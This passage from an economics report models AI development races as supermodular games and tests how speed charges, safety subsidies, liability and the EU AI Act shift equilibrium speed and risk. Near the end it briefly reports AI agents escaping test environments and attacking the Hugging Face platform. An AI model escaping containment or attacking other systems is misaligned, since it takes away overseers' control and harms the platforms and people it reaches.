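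In a correlated equilibrium, a random device recommends an action to each player, and no player gains by departing from the recommendation, given what they can infer from it about the others. Suppose both developers watch the same coin toss and go at speed 0.854 after heads and 0.146 after tails. Neither has reason to deviate, so this is a correlated equilibrium, with an average speed of 0.5.

None of these concepts allows an action that the elimination removes. A strongly dominated action is not a best reply to any belief, because another action does better whatever the player's rivals do. No player chooses it in a mixed or correlated equilibrium, and no rationalizable belief gives it any weight. The players' beliefs therefore cover only the actions that survive the first round, and the same argument applies to each later round. Every pure, mixed and correlated equilibrium, and every rationalizable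 choice, must lie between the slowest and fastest equilibria. In a game with only one equilibrium, such as the arms race between two countries, all of these concepts give the same prediction.

### Equilibria between the extremes

In his 1990 paper, Vives proved that games with strategic complementarities always have an equilibrium, even if payoffs lack the single peak or flat top in a player's own action that economists usually assume. Under stronger conditions, he showed that the equilibria form a complete lattice, meaning that any group of them has a lowest equilibrium at or above them all and a highest one at or below them all. He also studied games with private information and what happens when players repeatedly reply to one another's last move. As Vives and Vravosinos state his result on these replies, simultaneous best replies from any starting point approach the range between the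 lowest and highest equilibria.

The lattice matters when there are more than two developers, because some equilibria may then be faster for one group and slower for another. In *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games*, Neary (2026) gives an example with six players in a network. Each chooses between a low and a high action and prefers the high one if more than 60 per cent of its neighbours choose it. The game has four equilibria. All six players choose low in one and high in another. In each of the other two, a different group of four players chooses high. Neither of these two lies above the other, because each has some players choosing high who choose low in the other. The game still has a largest equilibrium, where everyone chooses high, and a smallest, where everyone chooses low.

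Neary uses best replies that move in only one direction, a technique that goes back at least to Topkis in 1979, to find which equilibria players can reach from a given starting point. He first lets players only lower their actions, until none wants to, and then lets them only raise their actions. The result is the lowest equilibrium that players can reach by adjusting one at a time. Reversing the two stages gives the highest. Neary's proofs concern games with two actions, but he notes that the results extend to longer ordered scales of actions if each player always has a single best reply.

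In the speed game, the order in which developers adjust can change the outcome. Suppose one developer goes at 0.854 and the other at 0.146. If the fast one adjusts first, it slows to 0.146 and both stay there, but if the slow one adjusts first, both end at 0.854. If both start at 0.45, every order of moves leads to the slow equilibrium. The range of outcomes developers can reach from a known starting point may therefore be much narrower than the gap between the fastest and slowest equilibria.

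### From best replies to policy

To introduce policy, write each payoff as f_n(x_n, x_−n, τ), where τ is a parameter that the players take as given. Milgrom and Roberts add a fifth condition, A5, which is the sign condition:

f_n(x′_n, x_−n, τ) − f_n(x_n, x_−n, τ) does not fall as τ rises, if x′_n > x_n.

It must hold for every player and for all actions of the rivals. With smooth payoffs, it is enough that

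∂²f_n/∂x_ni∂τ ≥ 0

for each action i of each player n. In words, the parameter must never make a higher action less rewarding at the margin. A charge on speed does just that, so the analyst applies the condition to its negative. In the speed game, the cross-derivative of a developer's payoff in its own speed and −t is 1, so the condition holds.

By Theorem 6, the smallest and largest equilibria do not fall when such a parameter rises. Its proof combines a theorem about individual choice with one about repeated best replies.

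Topkis's theorem about individual choice is easiest to follow when speed is the only action. Let x′ be a developer's largest best reply to its rivals' fixed speeds at a low value of τ, and let x be any slower speed. At that value, moving up from x to x′ cannot reduce the developer's payoff, because x′ is optimal. By A5, the gain from this move does not shrink when τ rises. No slower speed can therefore do better than x′ at the higher value of τ, so the largest best reply is at least x′. A similar argument shows that the smallest best reply cannot fall either.

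For players with several actions, Topkis's theorem also uses A3. If one plan is optimal at the higher value of τ and another at the lower, their join is optimal at the higher value and their meet at the lower. The theorem also applies with the rivals' actions in place of τ and A4 in place of A5, so best replies in a supermodular game rise with the rivals' actions.

The other ingredient is Tarski's fixed-point theorem of 1955. Let B(x) be the list of every player's largest best reply to the list of actions x. A fixed point is a list that B leaves unchanged. Tarski's theorem is that if B never falls when x rises, and the possible lists form a complete lattice, then B has a largest fixed point,

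x̄ = sup{x : B(x) ≥ x}.

The symbol sup means the least upper bound. The braces contain the lists in which each player's largest best reply is at least as high as the player's own entry.

Every list x in the set satisfies x ≤ x̄, so x ≤ B(x) ≤ B(x̄). B(x̄) is therefore an upper bound for the set, and x̄ is the least upper bound, so x̄ ≤ B(x̄). Applying B to both sides gives B(x̄) ≤ B(B(x̄)), so B(x̄) belongs to the set and cannot exceed x̄. Hence B(x̄) = x̄. Every Nash equilibrium also belongs to the set, because no player's equilibrium action exceeds its largest best reply, so x̄ is the largest equilibrium. The smallest equilibrium is the greatest lower bound of the lists in which no player's action is below its smallest best reply.

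When τ rises, B(x) does not fall for any x, by Topkis's theorem. Every list x that satisfied B(x) ≥ x still does, so the set of such lists can only grow, and its least upper bound, the largest equilibrium, cannot fall. The set that defines the smallest equilibrium can only shrink, so its greatest lower bound cannot fall either. This completes the proof of Theorem 6.

In the speed game with equal speeds, the set for the fastest equilibrium consists of the speeds whose best reply is at least as fast. Without a charge, it runs from 0 to 0.146 and from 0.5 to 0.854. A charge of 0.02 lowers every best reply by 0.02, or to zero if it was already below 0.02, and the set shrinks to the speeds from 0 to 0.104 and from 0.611 to 0.785. The fastest equilibrium is the top of the set, so it falls from 0.854 to 0.785. The new middle equilibrium is 0.611, and Theorem 6 does not restrict which way the middle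 equilibrium moves.

Economists traditionally work out how an equilibrium responds to a change by differentiating the equations that define it. This works only if the payoffs are smooth and the equilibrium still exists after the change. Tarski's theorem needs neither assumption because it compares the highest point of one set with the highest point of another, so best replies can jump upwards and equilibria can appear or vanish.

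Vives and Vravosinos state the result without crediting it to any single paper. If the parameter has increasing differences with each player's actions, then when the parameter rises, the largest and smallest equilibria each rise or stay the same. Players who then start from any equilibrium of the old game and keep choosing best replies reach a new equilibrium that is at least as high.

### When developers randomise or make mistakes

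Theorem 6 also limits mixed equilibria, because they lie between the extremal ones. Tarski's theorem in its original form does not apply to them directly, because lotteries over actions may not form a lattice. Suppose a developer chooses speed and safety effort, each either high or low. One lottery gives equal chances of both being high and both being low. Another gives equal chances of only speed being high and only safety effort being high. Many lotteries are lower than both of these, but there is no highest one among them. An equal chance of both being low and only speed being high is as high as a lottery can be while staying lower than the first two. The same is true of an equal chance of both being low and only safety effort being high, and neither is higher than the other.

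*Monotone Comparative Statics without Lattices* (Che, Kim and Kojima, 2019) proves a version of Tarski's theorem that needs only a largest and a smallest element and a mild form of completeness. The latest revision (March 2026) uses this to show that mixed equilibria lie between the extremal pure ones even if payoffs jump, which Milgrom and Roberts's continuity condition excludes. One of the paper's applications is price competition, where a slight price cut can win a whole block of customers. An AI race in which the smallest lead wins the entire prize would have similar jumps, but it would still need the right complementarities for the result to apply.

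Che and colleagues also extend the theory to perfect equilibria, which are limits of equilibria in games where every player has a small chance of choosing any action by mistake. They show that these equilibria respond to policy in the same monotone way, so the direction of the effect doesn't depend on developers always carrying out their plans exactly.

### Charging both developers or only one

The table shows the effect of three policies in the speed game. Each pair gives developer i's speed, then developer j's.

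| Policy | Slowest equilibrium | Fastest equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| No charge | 0.146, 0.146 | 0.854, 0.854 |
| Charge of 0.02 on both | 0.104, 0.104 | 0.785, 0.785 |
| Charge of 0.02 on developer i only | 0.117, 0.130 | 0.819, 0.831 |
| Charge of 0.02 on developer i, payment of 0.02 to developer j | 0.135, 0.160 | 0.840, 0.865 |

When the charge falls on both developers, speed drops by 0.042 in the slowest equilibrium and by 0.069 in the fastest. The charge itself lowers each developer's best reply by only 0.02. The rest of the drop occurs because each developer slows further in response to its rival slowing.

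A government may be able to charge only the developers within its own jurisdiction. Suppose two developers, i and j, are at the fastest equilibrium and the government charges only i. Developer i slows from 0.854 to 0.834. Developer j pays nothing, but it now faces a slower rival, so it slows to 0.841. Developer i responds by slowing to 0.826, then j slows to 0.836, and the process continues until they reach 0.819 and 0.831. The theorem covers this case because the sign condition in A5 is weak, so it allows the charge to have no direct effect on j's return to speed.

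Charging only one developer lowers the two speeds in the fastest equilibrium by a total of 0.057, compared with 0.138 when both pay. About two fifths of the smaller reduction comes from the rival slowing down, even though it is outside the government's reach.

The sign condition fails if the government uses the revenue from developer i to pay developer j 0.02 per unit of speed. A government might do this to favour a national champion. This policy lowers the return to speed for i and raises it for j, so neither the policy parameter nor its negative satisfies A5 for both players. In the fastest equilibrium, i slows from 0.854 to 0.840 while j speeds up to 0.865. The game is still supermodular and the procedure finds its fastest and slowest equilibria, but Theorem 6 does not apply.

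### Direction without size

The theorem shows only that a charge satisfying the sign condition does not raise the fastest or slowest equilibrium. Each may fall by any amount or stay the same. Suppose the developers in the speed game can choose speeds only in steps of 0.1, perhaps because they must commit whole data centres. The slowest equilibrium is then 0.1 for both and the fastest is 0.9. A charge of 0.02 on both developers moves neither equilibrium, because 0.1 and 0.9 are still the available speeds closest to the ideal replies. A charge of 0.03 lowers the fastest equilibrium to 0.8 but leaves the slowest at 0.1.

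A small addition to the argument can rule out the possibility that the fastest equilibrium stays the same. In the original speed game, any positive charge lowers a developer's best reply to a rival's speed of 0.854, so both developers choosing 0.854 is no longer an equilibrium. Since the fastest equilibrium cannot rise, it must fall, though this argument doesn't show how far.

How far a policy moves an equilibrium depends on how strongly developers react to one another. *Games of Strategic Complementarities* (Vives 2007) gives a formula for identical players with an S-shaped best reply much like the one in the speed game. A small policy change moves a stable equilibrium by 1/(1 − r′) times the policy's direct effect on the best reply. Here r′ is the slope of the best reply at that equilibrium, which is how much a player's best action rises when the others all raise theirs by one unit.

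In the speed game without a charge, the slope is 0.6 at both the slowest and fastest equilibria, so the multiplier is 2.5. A charge of 0.02 should therefore lower both equilibria by 0.05. It actually lowers the slowest by 0.042, because the slope falls to about 0.45 along the way, and the fastest by 0.069, because the slope rises to about 0.81. The multiplier is therefore reliable only for changes smaller than this one.

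For a real AI race, the slope is a far greater source of uncertainty than the approximation, because the evidence of how developers react to one another is only indirect. If a developer cuts its speed by 0.3 units for each unit its rivals cut theirs, the multiplier is about 1.4. If it cuts by 0.9 units, the multiplier is 10. The theorem gives the same direction of change in both cases.

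## Testing a safety subsidy

A charge on speed gives developers a direct reason to slow down. A safety subsidy is less direct, because the government pays for safety effort, such as testing models for dangerous behaviour, and each developer still chooses its own speed. Development may speed up or slow down, depending on how safety effort changes the developer's return to speed. If safer systems cause fewer costly accidents, developers have less to lose by going fast, so the subsidy encourages speed. It discourages speed if safety work uses engineers and chips that would otherwise go to capability work.

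### Adding safety effort to the speed game

In the speed-and-safety game, each developer chooses a speed s_i and a safety effort e_i, both between 0 and 1. Developer i's payoff is

u_i = s_i(0.195 + 0.76S(s_j)) − s_i²/2 − L·s_i(1 − e_i) + σe_i − 0.1e_i²,

where L = 0.1 and σ is the subsidy per unit of effort. The term L·s_i(1 − e_i) is what the developer expects to lose through its own accidents, such as outages, recalls and compensation payments. This loss grows with speed, and an effort of e_i removes that fraction of it. Effort costs 0.1e_i². The payoff omits the damage done by the rival's speed, which has no effect on the developer's choices.

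An extra unit of effort brings in 0.1s_i + σ and costs 0.2e_i, so the developer chooses

e_i = 0.5s_i + 5σ.

A faster developer has more to lose and therefore makes more effort. Substituting this effort into the condition for the best speed gives

s_i = 0.1 + 0.8S(s_j) + 0.526σ.

Without a subsidy, this is the best reply from the original speed game, so the equilibrium speeds are again 0.146, 0.5 and 0.854. With a subsidy, developers behave as if the government were paying them to go faster, at about half the rate it pays for effort.

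Suppose the subsidy is 0.02 and the rival's speed at first stays fixed. The developer raises its effort by 0.1, which lowers its expected loss per unit of speed by 0.01. It therefore speeds up by 0.01, which gives it slightly more to lose, so it adds slightly more effort. Once these adjustments settle, its speed has risen by 0.0105. Its rival does the same, and each then responds to the other's higher speed.

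An analyst can predict the direction without solving the game. The cross-derivatives that matter are

∂²u_i/∂s_i∂e_i = L = 0.1,

∂²u_i/∂s_i∂s_j = 4.56s_j(1 − s_j),

∂²u_i/∂e_i∂σ = 1,

and the others are zero. Effort makes the developer's own speed more rewarding, as A3 requires, and a faster rival never makes it less rewarding, as A4 requires. The subsidy raises the return to effort and has no direct effect on the return to speed, so it meets the sign condition, A5. By Theorem 6, neither speed nor effort falls in the slowest or the fastest equilibrium.

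The subsidy's predicted effect on speed depends on L, the developer's loss from an accident. If L were 0, the subsidy would raise the developer's effort and leave its speed unchanged.

### Speed and risk at the two equilibria

People usually want slower development because they expect it to be safer, so the subsidy's effect on risk matters at least as much as its effect on speed. A simple measure of the risk from one developer is s(1 − e), its speed multiplied by the fraction of the danger that remains after its safety effort. This measure is an index, not a probability, and the table shows how it changes with the subsidy.

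| Subsidy σ | Slowest: speed | Effort | Risk | Fastest: speed | Effort | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.146 | 0.073 | 0.136 | 0.854 | 0.427 | 0.489 |
| 0.01 | 0.160 | 0.130 | 0.140 | 0.866 | 0.483 | 0.448 |
| 0.02 | 0.176 | 0.188 | 0.143 | 0.877 | 0.539 | 0.405 |

The subsidy of 0.02 raises speed and effort in both equilibria, as the theorem predicts, but it cuts risk by 17 per cent in the fastest equilibrium and raises it by 6 per cent in the slowest. The theorem allows risk to move in either direction, because risk rises with speed and falls with effort.

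The subsidy raises risk when it increases speed by a larger factor than it reduces the fraction of danger that remains after safety effort, 1 − e. In the slowest equilibrium, speed rises by about 20 per cent and the remaining fraction falls by 12 per cent, so risk rises. In the fastest, speed rises by only 3 per cent and the remaining fraction falls by almost 20 per cent, so risk falls. Effort rises by a similar amount in both, but a small absolute increase in speed is a large proportional increase for a slow developer. The slow developer also makes little safety effort, so each extra unit of speed adds nearly its full danger.

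Whether the subsidy raises risk depends on the coefficients. If L were below about 0.063, and the returns to speed were adjusted to keep the unsubsidised speeds the same, a small subsidy would lower risk in the slowest equilibrium too. Knowing that safety and speed are complements is therefore enough to predict which way a subsidy moves speed, but predicting which way it moves risk also requires an estimate of how strongly the two are linked.

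A larger subsidy can do more damage to a slow industry. When σ exceeds about 0.052, the slow equilibrium no longer exists, and both developers move at a speed of about 0.91. Although they put a great deal of effort into safety, risk is 0.26, nearly twice its level in the slow equilibrium without a subsidy. In an industry that was already racing, the same subsidy would cut risk from 0.489 to 0.26.

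Better safety can also fail to end the race in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where danger depends on how far the leading developer's capability is ahead of safety. Safety advances at a steady rate, and racing can remain an equilibrium even when that rate is almost as high as the developers' maximum speed.

### When safety and speed compete

The opposite case arises when safety work uses staff or computing power that a developer would otherwise use to go faster. Suppose each unit of safety effort adds 0.1 to the cost of a unit of speed, even after allowing for fewer accidents. Suppose also that developers earn 0.1 per unit of effort without a subsidy, perhaps because some customers insist on testing. The payoff becomes

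u_i = s_i(0.145 + 0.76S(s_j)) − s_i²/2 − 0.1s_i e_i + (0.1 + σ)e_i − 0.1e_i².

The cross-derivative between speed and safety effort is now −0.1, so A3 fails. Reversing the order on safety effort, so that less effort counts as a higher action, makes the two actions complements and the game supermodular. A subsidy reduces the reward for lower safety effort, so the sign condition holds for the negative of the subsidy. Theorem 6 then implies that the subsidy does not raise speed or lower safety effort in either extremal equilibrium.

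With these coefficients, the unsubsidised speeds are the same as before. A subsidy of 0.02 lowers speed from 0.146 to 0.123 in the slowest equilibrium and from 0.854 to 0.824 in the fastest. Risk falls from 0.084 to 0.057 in the slowest and from 0.791 to 0.668 in the fastest. In this case the theorem also implies that risk falls, because slower development and more safety effort both reduce it.

A fixed budget can produce the same result even if safety prevents costly accidents. Suppose a developer always divides all its computing power between speed and safety, so that e_i = 1 − s_i and it has only one decision to make. A subsidy of σe_i then equals σ − σs_i, which is a fixed payment minus a charge of σ on each unit of speed, so the subsidy slows development. If the developer can also leave some computing power for other uses, the theorem may not apply in either order. The shared budget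 violates A1 in the usual order, and the reversed order violates A3 whenever safety makes speed more rewarding.

Whether safety and speed compete probably depends on how quickly a developer can expand. A developer can't easily add experienced researchers or installed chips within a few months, so a sudden subsidy might draw existing ones away from capability work. Over several years, the developer could use the money to hire people and buy chips, and the savings from fewer accidents would matter more. The same subsidy could therefore slow development at first and speed it up later.

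### More safety research in Gan's race

In Gan's baseline race, the labs use 50 per cent of their computing power for capability research and 5 per cent for safety. When Gan requires every lab to use 25 per cent for safety, capability research rises to 75 per cent. The extra safety research thus makes the race faster, as in the speed-and-safety game, but the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 per cent.

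The labs speed up because extra safety research lowers the benefit of waiting. In the baseline, a lab accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard by about 0.083, from a total of 1.39. Most of this threshold, about 0.075, comes from the contest for commercial leadership, which a safety requirement doesn't change. When safety knowledge has already removed much of the danger, a month of delay at the old pace lowers the hazard by less than 0.083, so the labs speed up their research.

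In Gan's calibration, the required fivefold increase in safety computing power speeds up the growth of safety knowledge by only about 62 per cent. Half of the baseline growth needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half has diminishing returns to computing power.

The predicted increase in capability research is probably too large. With 75 per cent going to capability and 25 per cent to safety, nothing remains for customers, who had 45 per cent in the baseline. Revenue from customers doesn't enter the labs' payoffs, so they lose nothing by giving it up, whereas a real company would be more reluctant. In Gan's intermediate case, safety gets 10 per cent, capability research rises to 58.9 per cent, and customers keep about 31 per cent. The probability of catastrophe falls to 67.5 per cent.

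Gan also considers a policy that makes safety research more productive instead of increasing its share. If each month of safety research produces 25 per cent more knowledge, capability research rises from 50 to 61 per cent. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent if the labs kept their old pace, but because they speed up, it falls only to 66 per cent. For productivity increases of between 25 and 100 per cent, the faster race cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the reduction.

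If safety research instead becomes 25 per cent less productive, the labs also speed up, to the maximum of 95 per cent, because waiting then produces so little knowledge that it is hardly worthwhile. More productive safety research removes more of the remaining danger each month but also leaves less to remove, so the benefit of waiting is greatest when productivity is intermediate. At the racing pace, Gan's baseline is close to that point. Better safety research can therefore speed labs up or slow them down within the same model, and the direction found at one level of productivity may not hold at another.

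These results show the effects of requiring safety research rather than subsidizing it, because the labs do not choose how much to do. Gan verifies numerically that each lab is doing its best given the others' choices, but does not prove that the equilibria are unique, so the figures may not show the effects on the fastest and slowest equilibria.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence calls for companies to do more to control their models but leaves them free to choose how fast to build them. President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026) describes it as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

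The accord has four layers, whose wording Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length. First, each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they pursue the goals their developers intend) and make sure the models do not hack into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them independently. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

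According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies told the government in December that they would form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026. They also committed to minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have the board committees review compliance by then.

Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab gains as much from speeding up as it did before. The accord could still reduce risk if audits led labs to do more safety research, and Gan uses the 25 per cent safety share to show by how much it might do so. With that share, the probability of catastrophe is 53.6 per cent if the labs choose their own speed, and 4.1 per cent if a common rule sets the same capability research share for every lab, at the level that maximises their joint payoff. Even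 if the four layers became law, each lab would still choose its own speed.

Minimum standards may also affect slow and fast industries differently. Suppose the government in the speed-and-safety game pays no subsidy but requires an effort of at least 0.2. Developers in the fastest equilibrium, which is also the more dangerous one, already choose 0.427, so the standard doesn't affect them. Developers in the slowest equilibrium must raise their effort from 0.073 to 0.2, which makes speed cheaper. Their speed rises from 0.146 to 0.180, and risk rises slightly, from 0.136 to 0.144.

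This example may exaggerate what the accord requires. Its auditors check whether a company's controls work as intended, and a company could pass without doing any more safety research. The accord could also slow development in a way that Gan's model leaves out. If every new model needs its own monitoring and audit, a company that develops models faster pays more, which slightly discourages speed. The effect would be stronger if a company had to complete the audit before releasing or using a model, but the accord includes no such waiting period.

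### Subsidies for safety data, compute and other resources

The effect of a subsidy also depends on who receives it. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies a company that supplies an AI model to several competing firms. The supplier and the firms can all pay for additional safety training, which reduces errors such as toxic language or unqualified advice. While the firms pay for any safety training of their own, the total amount behind each firm's system is

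(βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

Here λ is the firm's cost per unit of safety data, β measures how quickly more data reduces accidents, b is the cost of accidents when there is little safety data, and A measures how strongly costs affect the firm's profit. A subsidy to the firms lowers λ and raises the total. With β = 1, for example, halving λ raises the total by 41 per cent.

In the same circumstances, a subsidy to the supplier does not change total safety, because when the supplier does more safety training, each firm cuts its own by an equivalent amount. The subsidy adds to safety only when the supplier does so much that the firms stop paying for their own. A government that wanted safer AI products would therefore need to know who was paying for safety at the margin before deciding whom to subsidise.

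Tsoy's results are more favourable to subsidies than those of the speed-and-safety game, but Tsoy's model leaves out firms' choice of development speed, which is how a subsidy raises risk in that game. The firms do choose how much to sell, and safer systems lower their costs and so encourage them to sell more. But Tsoy assumes that accident costs are small compared with the profit on each sale, so sales hardly respond. The model also excludes catastrophic risks, which are the main reason for wanting to slow an AI race.

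Governments can also subsidise inputs that developers use for both safety and speed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between the two as they compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives, depending on whether the market is above or below a critical size.

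Above this size, achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the firms rather than a positive one, but they race anyway. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win. Extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because each can then put more into safety as well as speed. The researchers therefore suggest limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. The speed-and-safety game also combines a clear effect on speed with an ambiguous effect on risk, but it always has two developers, and whether risk rises or falls depends on which equilibrium they are in.

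Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) examine the price of computing power in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. Developers in their model buy compute and divide it between safety and performance. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning but may make its system harder to keep safe. The effect of a price change depends on three parameters: how well safety improves with compute (α), how well performance improves with compute (β), and how much safety suffers as performance improves (θ).

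If a developer multiplies both uses of compute by a factor c, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of

c^(α − θβ).

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so that quadrupling the compute for performance doubles performance. If θ is 0.5, doubling all compute improves the odds of avoiding disaster by 19 per cent, but if θ is 1.5, it worsens them by 16 per cent. This calculation is not a proof, because developers may divide their compute differently when the price changes. But Jensen and colleagues find the same threshold, α/β, when they solve for the equilibrium numerically. With identical developers, cheaper compute makes a disaster less likely if θ is below the threshold and more likely if it is above.

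The effect of subsidizing only one developer can depend on the size of the subsidy. When better performance makes safety sufficiently harder, a moderate subsidy increases the probability of disaster. If the subsidy is large enough, the other developers can no longer compete, so the favoured one can spend its cheap compute on safety, and the probability of disaster approaches zero. A moderate subsidy often reduces safety even when it goes to a developer that takes safety somewhat more seriously than its rival, because the rival cuts corners to keep up.

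Jensen and colleagues established these results by solving the model for many combinations of parameters, so the results may not hold for every combination. They report that the model rarely has more than one equilibrium, so the ambiguity they find does not come from developers switching between a slow race and a fast one. The success of a very large subsidy depends on the assumption that the prize for winning is fixed. If the favoured developer earned more by building a better system or finishing sooner, it would still have a reason to use its cheap compute for speed after its rivals had fallen behind.

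## Testing liability and risk awareness

A safety subsidy directly raises only the return to safety effort, while liability also changes the return to speed. A developer that must pay for the harm its systems cause earns less from additional speed, because going faster causes more accidents, and gains more from safety effort, because effort prevents them. These two effects push speed in opposite directions in the speed-and-safety game, because safety effort makes speed more rewarding there.

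### Why the usual test fails

Heavier liability means a higher L, the loss that a developer expects from its own accidents per unit of speed before any safety effort. The cross-derivatives of developer i's payoff with L are

∂²u_i/∂s_i∂L = −(1 − e_i),

∂²u_i/∂e_i∂L = s_i.

The first is negative unless effort has removed all the danger, and the second is positive unless the developer is idle, so neither L nor −L meets the sign condition. Counting less effort as the higher action would make liability lower the return to both actions, which would solve that problem, but it would violate A3 because speed and effort are complements. The game would then no longer be supermodular.

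The solution is to take effort out of the game. Neither developer's payoff depends on the other's effort, so an analyst can work out the best effort for each speed in advance and then study a game in speeds alone. Without a subsidy, the best effort is e_i = 5Ls_i. Substituting it into the payoff gives

v_i = s_i(0.195 + 0.76S(s_j) − L) − (0.5 − 2.5L²)s_i².

This reduced payoff is the most that developer i can earn at speed s_i. With speed as the only action, A3 and A4 both hold. The test for liability is a single derivative:

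∂²v_i/∂s_i∂L = −1 + 10Ls_i = −1 + 2e_i.

It is negative when effort is below one half. By Theorem 6, heavier liability therefore does not raise the slowest or fastest speed, as long as the effort developers would choose stays below one half at every feasible speed. At L = 0.1, a developer at the top speed of 1 would choose an effort of exactly 0.5, so the game already reaches this limit.

The table shows what happens when liability goes beyond the limit.

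| L | Slowest: speed | Effort | Risk | Fastest: speed | Effort | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.146 | 0.073 | 0.136 | 0.854 | 0.427 | 0.489 |
| 0.12 | 0.107 | 0.064 | 0.100 | 0.850 | 0.510 | 0.416 |
| 0.14 | 0.074 | 0.052 | 0.070 | 0.856 | 0.600 | 0.343 |

As liability L rises, speed falls by half in the slowest equilibrium. In the fastest, it falls slightly and then rises above its original level. Each extra unit of speed adds L(1 − e_i) to a developer's expected accident costs. In the fastest equilibrium, this amount rises from 0.057 to 0.059, then falls to 0.056 as the developer's extra safety effort more than offsets the heavier liability. If L doubled to 0.2, developers in the slowest equilibrium would stop, while those in the fastest would speed up to 0.931.

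Heavier liability lowers risk, measured as before by s(1 − e), in both equilibria, whereas the subsidy raised it in the slowest. Fast developers become safer without slowing down, which is a good result for anyone who cares about speed only because of the danger. Slow developers reduce both their speed and their safety effort, because effort reduces risk less at lower speeds, but their risk still falls by almost half.

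The test is somewhat stricter than necessary because it covers speeds that no developer would choose. When liability L rises from 0.10 to 0.12, the marginal return to speed falls at every speed below 0.909. No developer would go faster than 0.9 at either level of liability, so an analyst can discard the higher speeds as dominated and apply the theorem to the rest. This doesn't work for a rise from 0.10 to 0.14, because the marginal return falls only at speeds below 0.833 and the fastest equilibrium is above that.

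It is easier to determine which way liability moves the slowest equilibrium. If a developer's rival chooses a speed of 0.5 or lower, the developer's best reply is also 0.5 or lower at all three levels of liability. The theorem therefore applies to speeds of 0.5 or lower by themselves, where effort never exceeds 0.35.

The threshold is one half because the example assumes that cost rises with the square of effort. If it rose with the cube, the threshold would be two thirds. Near-perfect safety is probably very expensive in practice, so liability might slow actual developers over a wider range than it does in this example.

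Liability also has a clearer effect when safety and speed compete for the same staff or computing power. In the earlier version of the game where effort raises the cost of speed, liability meets the sign condition in the reversed order. Raising the accident loss by 0.02 lowers speed from 0.146 to 0.118 in the slowest equilibrium and from 0.854 to 0.752 in the fastest, and effort rises in both. These directions are guaranteed until the accident loss has risen by 0.1. Beyond that, the savings from preventing accidents exceed the cost of competing for resources, so speed and effort become complements again.

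### Fixed payments, caps and the European fines

These calculations assume that a developer's expected payment grows with its speed. A payment that is the same at every speed lowers the developer's profit but doesn't change its best reply. Tsoy finds the same distinction in the fees that AI suppliers charge. Fees per token (a small unit of text processed by a model) lead client firms to produce less, while flat subscription fees do not affect their output.

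A fixed payment can still change behavior if a developer can avoid it by leaving the industry. In the original speed game, a developer gains 0.011 from its own activity in the slowest equilibrium and 0.364 in the fastest. A fee of 0.02 for anyone who develops AI at all would therefore shut down the slow industry and have no effect on the fast one.

The effect of liability depends on how a developer's total expected payment changes with its speed. A fine of a fixed amount per accident makes that total rise with speed, because a faster developer expects more accidents, so it is not a fixed payment in this sense.

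A cap on the total payment can remove the incentive to slow down where it is most needed. Suppose developers in the speed game pay 0.02 per unit of speed, up to a maximum of 0.01. A developer reaches the maximum at a speed of 0.5 and pays nothing more for going faster. The slowest equilibrium falls from 0.146 to 0.104, as it would without a cap, but the fastest stays at 0.854. A company's assets limit ordinary liability in a similar way, since a company that an accident would bankrupt loses nothing more from a larger one.

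The European Union's AI Act shows how hard it can be to tell whether a penalty affects the speed of development. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for any provider with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission can impose a fine if a provider intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, withholds information, fails to take a measure it has requested, or refuses access to a model for evaluation. The amount depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement.

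Speed is not itself a ground for a fine, but a company in a hurry may break the rules more often or more seriously. Its fine would then rise with its speed until it reached the maximum. Once a company expects the maximum fine, going faster this year doesn't increase it, because the maximum depends on last year's turnover. Extra revenue this year would raise next year's maximum, but only by 3 per cent of that revenue.

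The European Commission also has a stronger power than fining. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can keep a model off the market as an urgent interim measure if there is a risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the Act. If releasing a model too early makes such an order more likely, the developer risks losing the sales it was hurrying to make.

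It is less clear whether either penalty affects development before release. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Act would not apply during testing. It would apply if a model got out of its test environment and affected the EU market, as happened when AI agents attacked the Hugging Face platform. According to the outlet, this broad reading could lead to the first legal disputes between the Commission and the companies. A developer that works quickly in private and keeps its models contained may therefore face no penalty until it releases one.

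Enforcement is also recent. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that the EU's AI Office gained its powers over these models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests on 24 August. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about agents that had escaped during tests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said enforcement always starts with requests for information but investigations can follow, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Developers still have little evidence of how a fine would depend on their conduct.

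### Racing at a negative expected value

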